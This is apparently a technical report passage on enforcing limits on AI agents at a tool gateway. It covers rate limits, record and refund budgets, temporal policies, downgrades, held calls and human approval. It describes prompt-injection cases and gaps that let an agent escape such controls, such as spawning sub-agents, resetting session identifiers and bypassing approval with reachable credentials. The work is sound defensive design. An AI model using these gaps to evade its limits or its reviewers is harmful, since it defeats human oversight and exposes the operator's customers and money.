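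AgentCore can limit requests, model tokens and open connections, because agents use resources in different ways. A limit on requests alone would restrain a retry loop, which produces many requests, but not a task that uses many tokens for reasoning or a long research session, which can hold a connection open while little data moves.

Limits also give people time to react. If the shop's staff need *D* seconds to notice a misbehaving agent and stop it, and the limit allows at most *N*(*D*) calls in that time, then

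damage ≤ *h* × *N*(*D*),

where *h* is the most harm that one call can do. A limit that looks strict per minute may still allow far too much if nobody looks at the alerts for an hour.

### Windows and token buckets

The simplest rate limit is a *fixed window*. The gateway divides time into windows of *W* seconds and keeps a count for each. A call at time *t* falls in window *k* = ⌊*t*/*W*⌋, and the gateway allows it if

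count(*k*) < *L*,

where *L* is the limit. It then adds one to the count, which is the part of a rate limit that makes it an obligation.

With a limit of 12 calls per clock minute, an agent can make 12 calls at 10:00:59 and another 12 at 10:01:00. The tool receives 24 calls in about a second, even though each minute stays within the limit.

A *sliding window* prevents this. The gateway stores the time of every call it allows, and allows a new one at time *t* if

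(number of calls allowed since *t* − *W*) < *L*.

No period of a minute can then contain more than 12 calls. The gateway has to store up to *L* times for each caller, which is trivial for 12 but less so for 10,000. A cheaper approximation keeps two fixed-window counts and gives the older one less weight as the current window passes:

estimate = count(*k*) + (1 − *f*) × count(*k* − 1),

where *f* is the fraction of the current window that has elapsed. The gateway allows a call if it would not take the estimate above *L*. This treats the previous window's calls as evenly spread. If the agent in fact made all 12 in the last second of the previous minute, the gateway allows one more every five seconds, which adds up to 23 calls in less than a minute. The approximation prevents the sudden double burst, but it doesn't hold the agent to 12.

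A *token bucket* allows bursts on purpose. The bucket holds up to *b* tokens, which have nothing to do with a model's text tokens. It gains *r* tokens a second, and each call uses one. If the gateway last updated the bucket at time *t*₀, then

tokens(*t*) = min(*b*, tokens(*t*₀) + *r*(*t* − *t*₀)),

and the gateway allows a call when the bucket holds at least one token. An agent that starts with a full bucket can make at most *b* + *rT* calls in *T* seconds.

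The shop's term of "12 calls a minute, with a burst of 10" describes a bucket of 10 tokens refilled at 0.2 a second. It allows up to 10 + 0.2 × 60 = 22 calls in any one minute, but an average of only 12 a minute over a long period. If the tool could handle at most 12 calls in any minute, the shop could use a bucket of 2 tokens refilled at 10 a minute.

Token buckets allow bursts of calls, which suits agents because they often look up several things at once and then spend time on the answer. AgentGuard, a small Python library, applies token buckets to an agent's tool functions. Users can configure it to warn about excess calls instead of blocking them.

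### How long it takes to copy the customer table

At 50 records a call, reading all 6,000 records takes 120 calls. The shop's bucket allows 10 immediately and one every five seconds after that, so the agent finishes in

(120 − 10) / 0.2 = 550 seconds,

or a little over nine minutes. The other algorithms make little difference:

| Limit | Most calls in any minute | Shortest time to read 6,000 records |
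|---|---|---|
| Fixed window, 12 calls a minute | 24 | About 8 minutes |
| Sliding window, 12 calls a minute | 12 | 9 minutes |
| Token bucket, 10 tokens, 0.2 a second | 22 | 9 minutes 10 seconds |
| Budget of 200 records a day | No limit on calls | About a month |

The cap on records per call matters more than the choice of algorithm. If the shop let each call return 500 records, the agent would need only 12 calls, and the same bucket would delay it by 10 seconds.

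With the budget, the gateway refuses the fifth full page, after the agent has read 200 records, or 3.3 per cent of the table. A limit of four calls a day would give the shop the same protection, but the support agent would have to stop after its fourth customer. Under a budget that counts records, it can look up 200 customers one at a time. The gateway should therefore count records to protect customer data and calls to limit database load, because those are the quantities that do the harm as they accumulate.

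By that test, the shop's policy has a gap. The gateway pays any refund of up to 100 dollars, but nothing limits the total. In an hour the bucket allows 10 + 0.2 × 3,600 = 730 calls, so a misled agent could pay out 73,000 dollars without exceeding any limit. A daily budget in dollars would close the gap.

If the record budget resets at midnight, an agent can read 200 records just before and 200 more just after, so the shop would do better to count over the last 24 hours. An agent that uses its whole budget every day will have read the entire table in about a month, so somebody should be told when an agent repeatedly reaches the limit. The call limit is still useful alongside the budget, because an agent can work out a hidden value from row counts while using almost none of its record budget.

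### Which key to count by

A gateway keeps a separate count for each value of a *key*, such as the agent's identity or the tool's name, so calls with the same value share an allowance.

If the shop counts calls and records by agent, and its support agent can start sub-agents with their own identities, each sub-agent gets a full bucket and its own record budget. Twelve sub-agents can then make all 120 calls at once, and thirty sub-agents with 200 records each can read the whole table in a day. This can happen without anyone intending it, when a model splits a large job into parallel parts for speed.

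| Key | What the limit contains | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | One faulty agent | Each sub-agent gets a new allowance |
| User | Everything that agents do for one person | One busy agent uses up the allowance of that person's other agents |
| Session | One runaway conversation | A new session starts a new count |
| Tool | Load on the system behind the tool | One caller can use up everyone's share |
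| Task | More actions than the job needs | Somebody trusted has to say where a task begins and ends |

A gateway can limit requests by several keys at once. According to AWS's *Add rate limits to a gateway*, a request to AgentCore's gateway must pass every limit that applies to it. AWS's *Configure rate limits for AI traffic on AgentCore gateway* gives an example in which a group of users shares 100 requests a minute. One user could use all 100, so AWS adds a limit of 20 for each user, which means it takes at least five users to exhaust the group's allowance.

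Whether a per-user count includes the agent's calls depends on how the agent authenticates. If the agent exchanges the user's token for one that lets it act for the user, its calls carry the user's identity and the user's limits apply. If it obtains a token in its own name, the user's limits don't apply, and AWS recommends a separate limit on the agent's identity. An organization that gave every sub-agent a token in its own name would again have one allowance per sub-agent.

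Configuration mistakes can also disable a limit without raising an error. If an AgentCore limit names one user and has no catch-all entry, every other user bypasses it. AWS also advises against keys that take endless new values, such as request IDs, because each request would get a new bucket and no bucket would ever run out.

For the customer table, the shop needs a count that doesn't depend on who is asking. It could keep the limit of 200 records per user and add a limit for all agents combined, which would still apply to an attacker who found a way to create identities. However, one attacker could then use up the day's allowance and block every other agent's lookups.

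### Refusing, delaying and queueing

When a call exceeds a limit, the gateway can refuse it straight away. HTTP has a status code for this, 429 or "Too Many Requests", which Amazon's API Gateway returns when a caller exceeds a limit or quota, according to AWS. A `Retry-After` header can state how long to wait. A sample response in Workjet's *Rate Limiting*, the documentation of a small software vendor, gives a limit of 60 requests, none remaining and a wait of 23 seconds. With a token bucket, the gateway can calculate the wait as

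(1 − tokens) / *r*,

which comes to five seconds for the shop's bucket when it is empty.

The client software receives these fields but may not pass them to the model. A well-written client waits five seconds and sends the call again without involving the model. Another client may tell the model only that the call failed. The explanation is more likely to reach the model in an MCP tool result with `isError` set to true.

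A model that reads "rate limit exceeded" may call the tool again immediately. It cannot wait by itself, because it produces its next step as soon as the software runs it. Each attempt uses another model step, which costs money even though the tool never runs. A limit on tool calls can therefore set off the kind of retry loop that AWS describes. To stop the loop, the platform that runs the agent needs its own token limit, or a rule that ends the run after several refusals in a row.

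The explanation should also distinguish a short wait from an exhausted budget. "Try again in 5 seconds" is useful when the bucket is empty. Once the day's 200 records are used up, the gateway should tell the agent that no retry will succeed today and to pass the case to staff. In tests by Ma and colleagues, agents repeated fewer denied calls when they received an explanation, although those calls were denied for other reasons.

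Instead of refusing a call, the gateway can delay it until a token is available. The call takes longer, but the agent wastes no model steps on a refusal. An agent that makes one call at a time waits at most five seconds. If it sends 20 calls at once to a full bucket, the last waits 50 seconds, and the client may give up before then. If the client gives up on `issue_refund` and sends it again, it may cause two refunds, because the gateway still has the first call and will forward it. The gateway should drop a delayed call when its client disconnects, and the payment tool should accept an identifier that lets it recognise a repeated request.

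For longer waits, the gateway can queue the call, return a reference, and let the agent collect the result later. This works for a batch of reports that nobody needs for an hour. It is riskier for actions, since the customer may have cancelled the request or the agent may have lost its permission by the time the call runs. The gateway should evaluate the policy again before it forwards a queued call. It also has to limit the queue's length, or a runaway agent will fill it and make everyone else wait.

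Delaying a call works best when the wait is a few seconds. When a budget is exhausted, refusal works better because a delay would only hide the problem from the agent and from staff.

### Parallel calls and reservations

Suppose the support agent has read 150 of the 200 records it is allowed per day and sends two calls at once for 50 records each. If the gateway checks both calls before it updates the count, both pass, and the agent reads 250 records that day. The gateway has to check and update the count in one indivisible step. If it runs as several copies, they also need to share one count, because three copies with separate counts would triple every limit.

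Even then, the gateway doesn't know how many records a call will return until the tool has run. One solution is to *reserve* the maximum in advance. For a budget *B*, the gateway allows a call if

used + reserved + (most the call could use) ≤ *B*.

The first of the two calls reserves 50 records, which brings the total to 200, so the gateway refuses the second. If the first call returns only two records, the gateway counts two as used and releases the other 48. The agent can try again and ask for up to 48.

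The gateway can instead count usage after each call, allowing new calls while the recorded total is below the budget. This never rejects a call because a reservation was too large, but it can let an agent exceed the budget. An agent that starts the day by sending its full burst of 10 calls could receive 500 records before the gateway had counted any of them.

AgentCore counts model tokens in two steps, because nobody can know the length of a model's answer in advance. According to AWS's *Rate limit metrics*, the gateway estimates the input tokens before it forwards a request and records the actual input and output tokens afterwards. AWS acknowledges that use can temporarily exceed the limit between the two steps. Ordinary requests don't have this problem, since each counts as one and the gateway checks it before forwarding.

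Records are easier to control than model tokens because the gateway has the whole result before the agent receives any of it. The gateway can deduct records from the budget when it releases them, and pass on only as many as the budget still covers. The database does some unnecessary work, but the agent never exceeds its budget. A refund can't be held back once the payment tool has issued it, so the gateway has to reserve the amount before it forwards the call. If the tool doesn't respond, the gateway should keep the reservation until someone establishes whether the money moved.

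A reservation also needs a rule for calls that the gateway later blocks. AgentCore applies rate limits before it evaluates the access policy, so a call that the policy denies still counts against the allowance. In a shared bucket, a user without permission could use up the allowance of colleagues who have permission. AWS's remedy is to set a rate of zero for anyone the policy would deny, so the gateway rejects their calls without counting them against the shared bucket.

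Finally, the counting service can fail. AgentCore's rate limits fail open by default, meaning the gateway lets requests through if the service is down or it cannot work out the value of a key, so AWS advises customers not to rely on these limits alone for security. Failing open is reasonable for a limit that only spreads load, because a broken counter would otherwise stop all work. But the shop's record budget has to fail closed, because it exists to contain an attack.

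### Temporal policies and Dogwood

Some limits depend on what happened earlier, not just on a count. The shop might allow a refund only after the agent has looked up the customer, or only once per approval. Cedar cannot express such rules by itself because it evaluates one request at a time and gives the same answer to the same request whatever happened before (InfoQ, 2026), though this also makes its policies easier to audit.

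AWS released Dogwood, an open-source language, to fill this gap. Every valid Cedar policy is also valid in Dogwood, according to AWS's *Temporal policies*. Dogwood adds conditions about earlier events in a *session*, a series of calls that share an identifier. A condition can require that an event happened within a certain time or that something has stayed true since an event. It can also count events or add up a value across them.

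AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* includes a cumulative budget for bank transfers. Adapted to the shop, it would forbid any refund that takes the session's total above 1,000 dollars in 24 hours. In outline, without Dogwood's own syntax, the rule is:

```
recent = issue_refund requests in this session, last 24 hours
forbid issue_refund if sum(amount of each request in recent) > 1000
```

The sum includes the refund under evaluation, so ten refunds of 100 dollars pass and the eleventh fails. A separate rule has to permit refunds, because Dogwood denies by default.

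AgentCore records up to three kinds of event for an action: a `request` when the policy authorises it, a `response` when the tool succeeds, and an `error` when the policy denies the call or the tool fails. The policy above adds up requests, so it also counts refunds that the payment tool rejected, which is safer for a budget than undercounting.

Rules based on responses can miss calls still in progress. In one of AWS's examples, each approval covers one transfer, and the rule permits a transfer only if none has completed since the approval. By that wording, two transfers sent at the same moment would both pass, because neither has completed. AWS tells developers to wait for one action's response before starting another that depends on it, but an agent manipulated by planted text might not follow this advice.

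The larger weakness is that the caller supplies the session identifier, and AWS states that a caller can reset a count by starting a new session. The refund budget would therefore not limit an agent that could choose its own identifier. The platform that runs the agent has to set the identifier where the model cannot change it. Counts also reset when an administrator adds or updates a temporal policy, because AgentCore ends the sessions in progress and each agent continues in a new one with an empty history. An edit at midday would give every agent a second budget for the day.

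*Sapien* (2026) instead has the policy describe whole sequences of calls that the agent may make. The gateway permits a call only if the earlier calls plus the new one form the beginning of an allowed sequence. The notation extends regular expressions so that a policy can store a value from one call and compare it with an argument in a later one. This works well for rules such as "look up the customer, then refund that customer once". A support agent's ordinary work, in which any of three tools may come next, would be harder to specify in advance.

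### Budgets for a single task

A daily budget has to be large enough for a busy day, so it leaves a lot of room for misuse on a quiet one. A budget for a single task can be much smaller. *TraceGrant* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that works out such budgets from the user's request.

Before the agent reads any outside content, a language model translates the request into a *contract*. The contract lists the permitted actions, the steps the task requires and how many times the agent may call each tool. Ordinary code rejects the contract if it is inconsistent. If a shop employee asked the agent to refund Ana Ruiz for her damaged parcel, the contract could allow one call to `issue_refund`, and a planted instruction that the agent read later could not raise that limit.

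During the task, the system keeps a ledger of completed steps, accepted evidence and remaining budget. When the decision point allows an action, it issues a single-use certificate for one tool and its exact arguments. The enforcement point uses up the certificate when it sends the call, without waiting for the result, so two simultaneous calls cannot share it. To retry, an agent has to return to the decision point, which checks the ledger again.

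Liao and colleagues tested the checks by altering valid sequences of actions and submitting the altered actions directly to the decision point. It rejected every attempt to repeat an action beyond its budget, but none when the checks were switched off. This shows that the mechanism works on the cases it was built for, but the test doesn't measure how often real agents repeat actions. In a full test on AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents under prompt injection, switching off all the runtime checks raised the success rate of attacks only from 0 to 0.76 per cent. Other parts of the system stopped most attacks, and the test didn't isolate the effect of the budgets.

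In a small sample, the budgets did not appear to stop the agent from recovering from legitimate failures, although a tight budget could be expected to block legitimate retries. The agent recovered in 16 of 20 such cases with the checks and 15 without them.

The quality of the contracts depends on the model that writes them. Liao and colleagues compared 97 generated contracts with references that one annotator wrote and another checked. Five were stricter than the reference and none was more permissive. The contracts were generated from benchmark requests, each of which has a definite answer. A request such as "Sort out the Leeds complaints" would give the model much less to base a numerical limit on.

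### What the record of past calls must contain

A gateway can enforce a budget or a temporal policy only if it has a trustworthy, ordered record of earlier calls. According to Millstone and colleagues, the gateway must apply history-dependent rules to a single, settled version of that record, and it must make decisions that share a key and a time window one after another. They designed a control for cumulative limits along these lines but did not include it in their released prototype.

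The record also has to be complete, because the gateway doesn't count refunds that bypass it. AgentCore's temporal policies need an identity token with each request so that the service can connect one agent's actions across several steps. AWS components pass the token on automatically within one account and region. If a request goes through a company's own servers, the company has to write code that forwards the token.

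Even a complete record helps only if the policy can identify the relevant details in each entry. *Tether* (2026) compares two Dogwood policies for an agent that must not upload a copy of a sensitive file. In the first, the agent has separate tools for writing and copying files, so each event names the files involved and the policy can forbid uploading any copy that the agent has not since overwritten. In the second, the agent has one general tool that runs shell commands, so each event contains only the text of a command and the policy can only approximate the rule. A shop that wants to limit refunds by amount should give its agent a refund tool with an `amount` argument, because a gateway cannot reliably add up amounts embedded in shell commands.

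## Downgrades to a safer action

In a *downgrade*, the gateway replaces the action an agent requests with one that the policy author considers safer. For example, the shop's gateway saves a refund above 100 dollars as a draft instead of blocking it. Redaction affects what the agent reads, and a rate limit affects when it may act. A downgrade changes what happens to money, messages and stored data, so a badly chosen one can itself do damage.

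### What "safer" has to mean

Let eff(*a*, *s*) be the set of changes that call *a* makes when the systems behind the tools are in state *s*. A substitute *a*′ can be safer than *a* in two ways. It may do only part of what the agent requested:

eff(*a*′, *s*) ⊆ eff(*a*, *s*).

Or someone may be able to undo it, which means that an action *u* is available for which

*u*(*a*′(*s*)) = *s*.

Saving an email as a draft instead of sending it meets only the second condition. The draft is a new effect, because sending the email would not have created one, but staff can delete the draft.

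The state *s* has to include everything the call affects. Suppose a tool marks customer records as deleted and also emails each customer a goodbye. Staff can restore the records but cannot recall the emails, so the action looks reversible only if *s* leaves out the emails.

The agent also needs permission for the substitute action. If the gateway copies the customer database into a test environment for the agent to experiment in, an agent limited to 200 records a day may gain access to all 6,000. The gateway should therefore check the substitute against the policy as if the agent had requested it.

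### Seven substitutions

The examples here give the shop a few more tools.

| Kind | The agent requests | The gateway does this instead |
|---|---|---|
| Lower an argument | `grant_access` for a contractor, with `hours: 72` | Grants access for 8 hours |
| Drop a field from a write | `update_customer` with a new phone number and `credit_limit: 5000` | Updates only the phone number |
| Read-only access | `open_document` for the price list, with `mode: "edit"` | Opens it with `mode: "view"` |
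| Draft | `send_email` to a supplier | Saves the same text as a draft |
| Dry run | `delete_customers` for accounts inactive since 2019 | Adds `dry_run: true`, so the tool only lists the accounts |
| Sandbox copy | `run_script` to correct addresses in the live database | Runs the script on a copy |
| Hold | `issue_refund` for 250 dollars | Keeps the call until a manager decides |

The shorter access period, the smaller update and the read-only document each fulfill part of the agent's request. The dry run and the hold change nothing in the shop's systems, and staff can delete a draft or a sandbox copy.

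A dry run is safe only if the tool supports it. A tool that ignores arguments it does not recognise would delete the accounts despite `dry_run: true`. The list from a dry run can also be out of date by the time someone orders the real deletion, because customers may have logged in since.

A sandbox protects only what the gateway has copied. If the address script also calls the shop's real email service, customers will receive messages about changes that exist only in the copy. The sandbox therefore needs its outside connections cut or replaced with dummies.

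Drafts and holds both leave the final step to a person. A draft is stored in the email or payment system, where anyone with access can edit it before sending, and the gateway may not be involved again. A held call stays at the gateway, which can make sure that it runs the same call the manager approved.

### Conditions for changing a write

Lowering a number or dropping a field may cause the tool to interpret the call in an unexpected way. Millstone and colleagues set conditions for both operations.

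First, the rule for fields that the agent may not write also applies to any dropped field. The tool must leave the stored value unchanged when the field is missing, or the gateway must deny the call. Otherwise, an update without `credit_limit` could erase the customer's limit or reset it to zero.

Second, the gateway may lower a number only if the tool's schema declares that lower is more restrictive. A lower refund is more restrictive, but a lower minimum password length is laxer. For some numbers, neither direction is safe. If an agent sets how many days the shop keeps its call recordings, the shop will destroy evidence sooner if the number is lowered and keep personal data longer if it is raised.

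Third, the gateway may not insert a default value. Suppose `issue_refund` refunds the full price when the call has no `amount`. The gateway should refuse the call and tell the agent to state an amount. If it inserted `amount: 100` instead, it would be adding a value that nobody had proposed.

Millstone and colleagues also forbid a policy from selecting records by a field that the gateway changes, because the result would then depend on the order in which the gateway applies the rules. Suppose one rule lets the agent update only orders with a discount below 20 per cent, and another lowers the discount in the agent's call from 30 to 15. The call qualifies only if the gateway lowers the discount first.

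These conditions have had little practical testing. The prototype from Millstone and colleagues contains code for dropping fields and lowering arguments, but its schemas for the work-tracking products Jira and ServiceNow don't mark any field as safe to omit or any argument as safe to lower. No call in the benchmark could therefore trigger either operation, and only synthetic tests exercised them. The benchmark did test a related control, which removes fields the agent isn't allowed to write, on partial updates in Jira.

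The prototype also relies on the schema's description of how missing fields are handled, without checking it. If the description is wrong, the gateway could corrupt data while following its policy exactly. An organization could test the description for its own tools by writing a record in a test system, updating it with one field missing, and reading it back.

### When a smaller write does more harm

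A write that the gateway has changed can satisfy all these conditions and still be a mistake. Suppose Ana Ruiz is owed 250 dollars, and a gateway that lowers refunds to the limit pays her 100. The amount was safe to lower, and the payment is a subset of what the agent requested. But the payment system now shows a completed refund for her order, so the agent may close the case, and a colleague who checks later will see nothing marked as unfinished.

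If the agent does notice the difference, it can request the remaining 150 dollars, receive another 100 and then request the last 50, which brings the total to the full 250 in three calls. Lowering a refund therefore either shortchanges the customer or fails to restrain the agent. A draft for the full 250 dollars avoids both problems, because the amount stays correct while a person decides whether to approve it.

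Cutting a deletion short can be worse. Suppose a business customer closes its account and the agent asks to delete the 1,000 rows linked to it, which include orders, invoices and addresses. If the gateway cuts the deletion to 10 rows, it may remove the addresses and leave orders that refer to them. The data was consistent before the call and would have been consistent after the full deletion. If *C*(*s*) means that the data in state *s* is consistent, then

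*C*(*s*) and *C*(*a*(*s*)) do not together imply *C*(*a*′(*s*)),

even when *a*′ does strictly less than *a*. Databases group such changes into a *transaction*, which takes effect completely or not at all. A gateway should treat a group like this as indivisible and allow, hold or deny all of it. Reads rarely have this problem, since the first 50 of 500 customers are still accurate records and the agent can request the next page.

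A draft helps only if someone reads it. If the shop's agents create 40 drafts a day and staff review 30, the backlog grows by 10 a day. After 20 working days, 200 drafts are waiting, and a new one takes almost seven days to reach the front. To the customer, this looks like a refusal that nobody told them about. A policy that creates drafts should name the people who review them and set a deadline. Before the policy goes live, somebody should compare how many drafts the agents will create each day with how many the staff can review.

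### Whether to tell the agent

The gateway saves Ana Ruiz's refund as a draft instead of paying it. It could then return "refund paid", as if the call had succeeded, or report that it saved a draft.

There are some arguments for not telling the agent about a downgrade. An agent told that its email was only drafted may look for another way to send it, whereas one that receives a success response will move on. Silence also hides the limit. If a planted instruction is steering the agent, an attacker who learns that a 250-dollar refund became a draft can try smaller amounts. Silent downgrades also work with existing agents, whose developers didn't plan for a refund that is neither paid nor refused.

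But the agent acts on what it reads. After reading "refund paid", it tells Ana Ruiz that the money is on its way and closes her complaint. If a manager then rejects the draft, the shop has made a false promise in writing, and nobody has a reason to check because the complaint is closed. The agent may also make other calls that are correct only if the payment happened, such as cancelling the replacement parcel. A false result can therefore cause harm that the unrestricted call would not.

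Hiding the limit is a weak reason to take that risk, because an attacker can find the limit by trying different amounts and watching the account. A daily dollar budget caps the loss even if the attacker knows the limit.

The gateway can also report what happened without explaining why:

```json
{
  "status": "draft_saved",
  "amount": 250,
  "paid": false,
  "message": "Staff will review this refund. It has not been paid."
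}
```

This answer contains no rule or threshold, but the tool's output schema must have a place for it. If the schema allows only `paid` and `failed`, the gateway should return an error with the explanation, or give agents a version of the schema that includes drafts.

Millstone and colleagues hold that when the gateway narrows a write, the operator must also make the change visible to the user responsible for it. The audit log should contain enough detail to reconstruct the change without copying sensitive values. In the shop's case, whoever supervises the support agent can look up both the refund it requested and the draft that replaced it.

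### Refusing and suggesting an alternative

A gateway can also refuse the call and leave the agent to choose a substitute. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks each tool call against rules on the tool's name and arguments. Each rule can specify a *fallback* for the calls it blocks, which can end the agent's run, ask the user to decide or return a message as if it were the tool's result. The default fallback returns a message that gives the reason for the refusal, adds "Please try other tools or arguments" and repeats the user's original task.

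In the running example, a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice, who wants a summary of recent emails posted to Slack. One of those emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an outside address. The agent calls `send_email`, but no rule permits the call, so the agent receives the fallback message. It then posts the summary to Slack.

A downgrade would have handled this badly. If the gateway had saved the email as a draft, the whole inbox would now be in the drafts folder, addressed to the attacker, and someone clearing the folder might send it. A gateway should refuse calls that nobody should have made and use downgrades for legitimate calls that are too large or too risky to run unreviewed.

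Refusal also keeps the agent accurately informed, since any alternative that runs is one it requested. However, it requires an extra model step and makes the outcome less predictable. With a downgrade, the policy author picks the substitute in advance, and it is always the same. An agent told to try other arguments might request a draft, split the refund into three, or give up. The gateway checks each new call against the same rules, so suggesting other arguments grants no extra permission, but it can lead the agent to a gap in those rules.

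Sometimes an agent makes an acceptable call too early, for example by changing a customer's plan before confirming who the customer is. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) addresses this with a graph of the steps that a company's policy requires. Before the agent answers each user message, a second language model, the verifier, tracks the agent's position in the graph and identifies the next unfinished step. If the agent tries to change data too soon, the software removes the call and returns instructions for the first missing step. It does not store the call, so the agent has to make it again once the step is done.

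Kang and colleagues tested the system on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. They counted a task as reliable only if the agent completed it in all four trials:

| Share of tasks completed in all four trials | No guard | Check and advice at the risky call | Guidance at every turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 46.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
| Retail | 59.6% | 60.5% | 61.4% |
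| Telecoms | 19.3% | 20.2% | 61.4% |

The middle column shows PolicyGuard, an earlier system that intervenes only when the agent tries to change data. It returns advice along with its refusal, much as a gateway would. The advice appears to have helped on the airline tasks, but it made almost no difference on the telecoms tasks, where the policy prescribes long sequences of diagnosis and instruction. An agent can make mistakes in those sequences before it makes any call that a gateway would flag. The retail differences were not statistically significant.

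The guidance is also easier to bypass than a gateway's refusal. After the software removes one premature call, it stops checking until the user's next message, so an agent that ignores the advice and immediately repeats the call will succeed. If the verifier fails, the agent continues without it. A gateway could return the same advice and still check every attempt.

### How a hold works

A hold suits a call that may be exactly right but needs a decision from someone outside the agent. The design by Millstone and colleagues attaches four things to it: who may decide, a deadline, the test that a decision has to pass, and a *snapshot* of the call. For Ana Ruiz's refund, the gateway might store this:

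```json
{
  "hold_id": "h_5c20",
  "agent": "support",
  "tool": "issue_refund",
  "arguments": { "order": "A-1187", "amount": 250 },
  "policy_version": 41,
  "approver": "refund_manager",
  "expires": "2026-11-20T17:00:00Z"
}
```

The agent cannot read or write the channel through which the manager answers, because a misled agent could otherwise approve its own refund.

The snapshot has to be complete and unchangeable. If it left out the order number, the agent might obtain approval for one order and have the money paid on another. Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Guarded Commits* that a log entry such as "Alice approved" does not identify what she approved. Their system stores a hash of the approved item, a short code computed from its contents. Before the action runs, a separate component compares this hash with the pending action and blocks the action if they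 differ. Only that component has the credential for the outside system. They note that coding agents often run with the user's own credentials within reach, which lets the agent skip the approval altogether.

A manager may want to approve 180 dollars instead of 250. Millstone and colleagues do not let an approval rewrite a call, so the manager would reject the hold and the agent would make a new request. Bindschaedler and colleagues allow edits, but the record must contain hashes of the original, the change and the result. The action can then use only the edited version.

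A hold ends when the manager approves or rejects the refund, or when the deadline passes. Expiry counts as a denial, so a forgotten hold never leads to a payment. OpenAI similarly advises developers to pause ambiguous or high-risk changes for human approval and to fail closed when no review is available. The gateway accepts only the first final decision. If the manager clicks "approve" a second after the deadline, the refund stays denied and the agent has to ask again.

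After an approval, the gateway must still avoid paying twice. Suppose it sends the refund and crashes before recording it. When it restarts, it cannot tell from its own log whether the money moved. The usual protection is an *idempotency key*, the identifier for repeated requests that delayed calls also need. Bindschaedler and colleagues derive the key from the hash of the approval record, which ties each approval to a single payment. This works only if the payment tool honours such keys.

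Most of this is still at the design stage. The prototype that Millstone and colleagues released can hold a call and show that nothing reached the tool, but it never resumes the call. Its snapshot also leaves out query parameters and headers. Millstone and colleagues describe a full version in their production system but did not evaluate it. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested their design by reconstructing approvals from 271,035 recorded cases of code review, translation and writing assistance, but did not compare it with a working approval system.

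### Approvals that go out of date

A tool call can become wrong while it waits to run, even if the call itself doesn't change. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, tested this with simulated bank transfers in Agno, a framework for building agents. A user approved a transfer on condition that a reserve stayed in the account, but another payment spent part of the money before the transfer ran. In all four such cases for each model tested, the transfer went ahead and broke the condition.

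Binding the approval to a snapshot would not have prevented this, because the call had not changed. The gateway has to check again just before it runs a held call, as it does with a queued call, for example to confirm that nobody has refunded the order in the meantime.

That check should also use the current policy. Bindschaedler and colleagues fix the policy version at the start of each transaction, which makes the decision easy to audit but would keep the old policy in force throughout a long wait. The prototype from Millstone and colleagues also leaves old holds in place when the policy changes. Cancelling them means repeating some reviews, but it is the safer default when money is involved.

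Users also change their minds while a call is held. In another of the Agno tests, the user withdrew one transfer and approved a different one in the same reply. The framework ran the withdrawn transfer before it processed the text of the reply, because the pending confirmation was a separate object that a chat message did not cancel. A gateway therefore needs an explicit way to withdraw a held call.

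### What a partial approval leaves to be done

Suppose the agent proposes to cancel two orders, and the manager approves the first and rejects the second. Deng and colleagues observe that this creates two duties. Someone has to complete the first cancellation, and the second order has to stay as it is. They define the work still outstanding as

pending = (actions approved in the latest decision) − (actions completed).

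A ledger of pending work keeps a list of unfinished items even when a tool accepts fewer than the agent proposed. It would also help with downgrades. If a gateway pays only $100 of an approved $250 refund, the ledger should list the remaining $150 as unfinished rather than show the refund as complete.

Deng and colleagues tested three models on 100 cases each, running every case once with an approval and once with a rejection. None of the 300 rejected actions happened. Of the 300 approved cases, 293 finished. In some of the other seven, the agent asked again about something the user had already approved, though in one of these it had a fair reason because the price had changed.

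The software around the models lost far more work. When Google's Agent Development Kit received two approvals in one combined reply, it carried out only one of the approved actions, in all three test tasks and with every model. It lost none when the approvals arrived in sequential replies. CrewAI, another framework, omitted 336 of 672 approved actions after a pause because it had saved the approvals but no longer treated the approved steps as waiting to run. After this was fixed, it completed all 672.

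Deng and colleagues also ran publicly shared workflows for n8n, an automation tool, and could compare approval with rejection in 59 of them. Four went ahead after a rejection. Three of these did not check the answer, and the fourth had a separate branch for rejections, but it set the status to "Approved". The researchers chose their cases to expose such faults, so the numbers do not measure how common they are in practice.

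A gateway that runs the held call itself avoids some of these failures, since it does not depend on the agent to repeat an approved request. It can still lose one approval among several, so its tests should include restarts and cases where some calls are approved and others rejected. The tests should also check that every approved call runs, because a gateway that runs nothing would pass any test that checks only rejections.

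### Approver fatigue

Each hold takes someone's attention. A manager who sees 60 refunds a day and finds nothing wrong with the first 50 is likely to read the rest less carefully. Millstone and colleagues warn that approval can become a rubber stamp, and advise reviewing the policy when the number of holds rises. If managers approve 99 per cent of refunds between 100 and 150 dollars, for instance, the shop could raise its threshold to 150 and leave them more time for larger refunds.

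Reusing earlier decisions also reduces the load on reviewers. Bindschaedler and colleagues allow this only if the policy version is the same, the new case matches the old one after normalisation, and the original reviewer's authority is still valid. The system then writes a new approval record that points to the earlier decision. When no earlier case matches, the request goes to a person.

Deciding what counts as a match is difficult because the comparison must include every fact that could affect the decision. If the shop compared refunds by customer and amount, a second request to refund Ana Ruiz 250 dollars would match the first, and the gateway would approve a duplicate payment. Adding the order number would not help, because the duplicate has the same one. The comparison would also have to include whether the shop has already refunded that order. Exact repeats are rare for refunds, so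 reuse is better suited to tasks like code review, where the same change can come back after an unrelated edit.

Bindschaedler and colleagues also consider rules that skip review for low-risk cases. When they replayed the translation records, they traced added disagreement with the recorded decisions to one such rule. Disagreement does not prove that the rule was wrong, but reviewers can use it to decide what to check.

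Asking for approval less often, at more important moments, may work better than either method. In Shi and colleagues' system, a language model updates the agent's permissions as the task proceeds. Updates that remove permissions take effect automatically, while those that add permissions need approval. In tests on AgentDojo, only 6 per cent of updates needed approval. Each approval covers a whole class of later calls, though, so a careless one does more damage than a single wrong refund. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that only allows or denies calls, and it can count an unanswered request for approval as a reason to deny.

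### Sending risky requests to a weaker model

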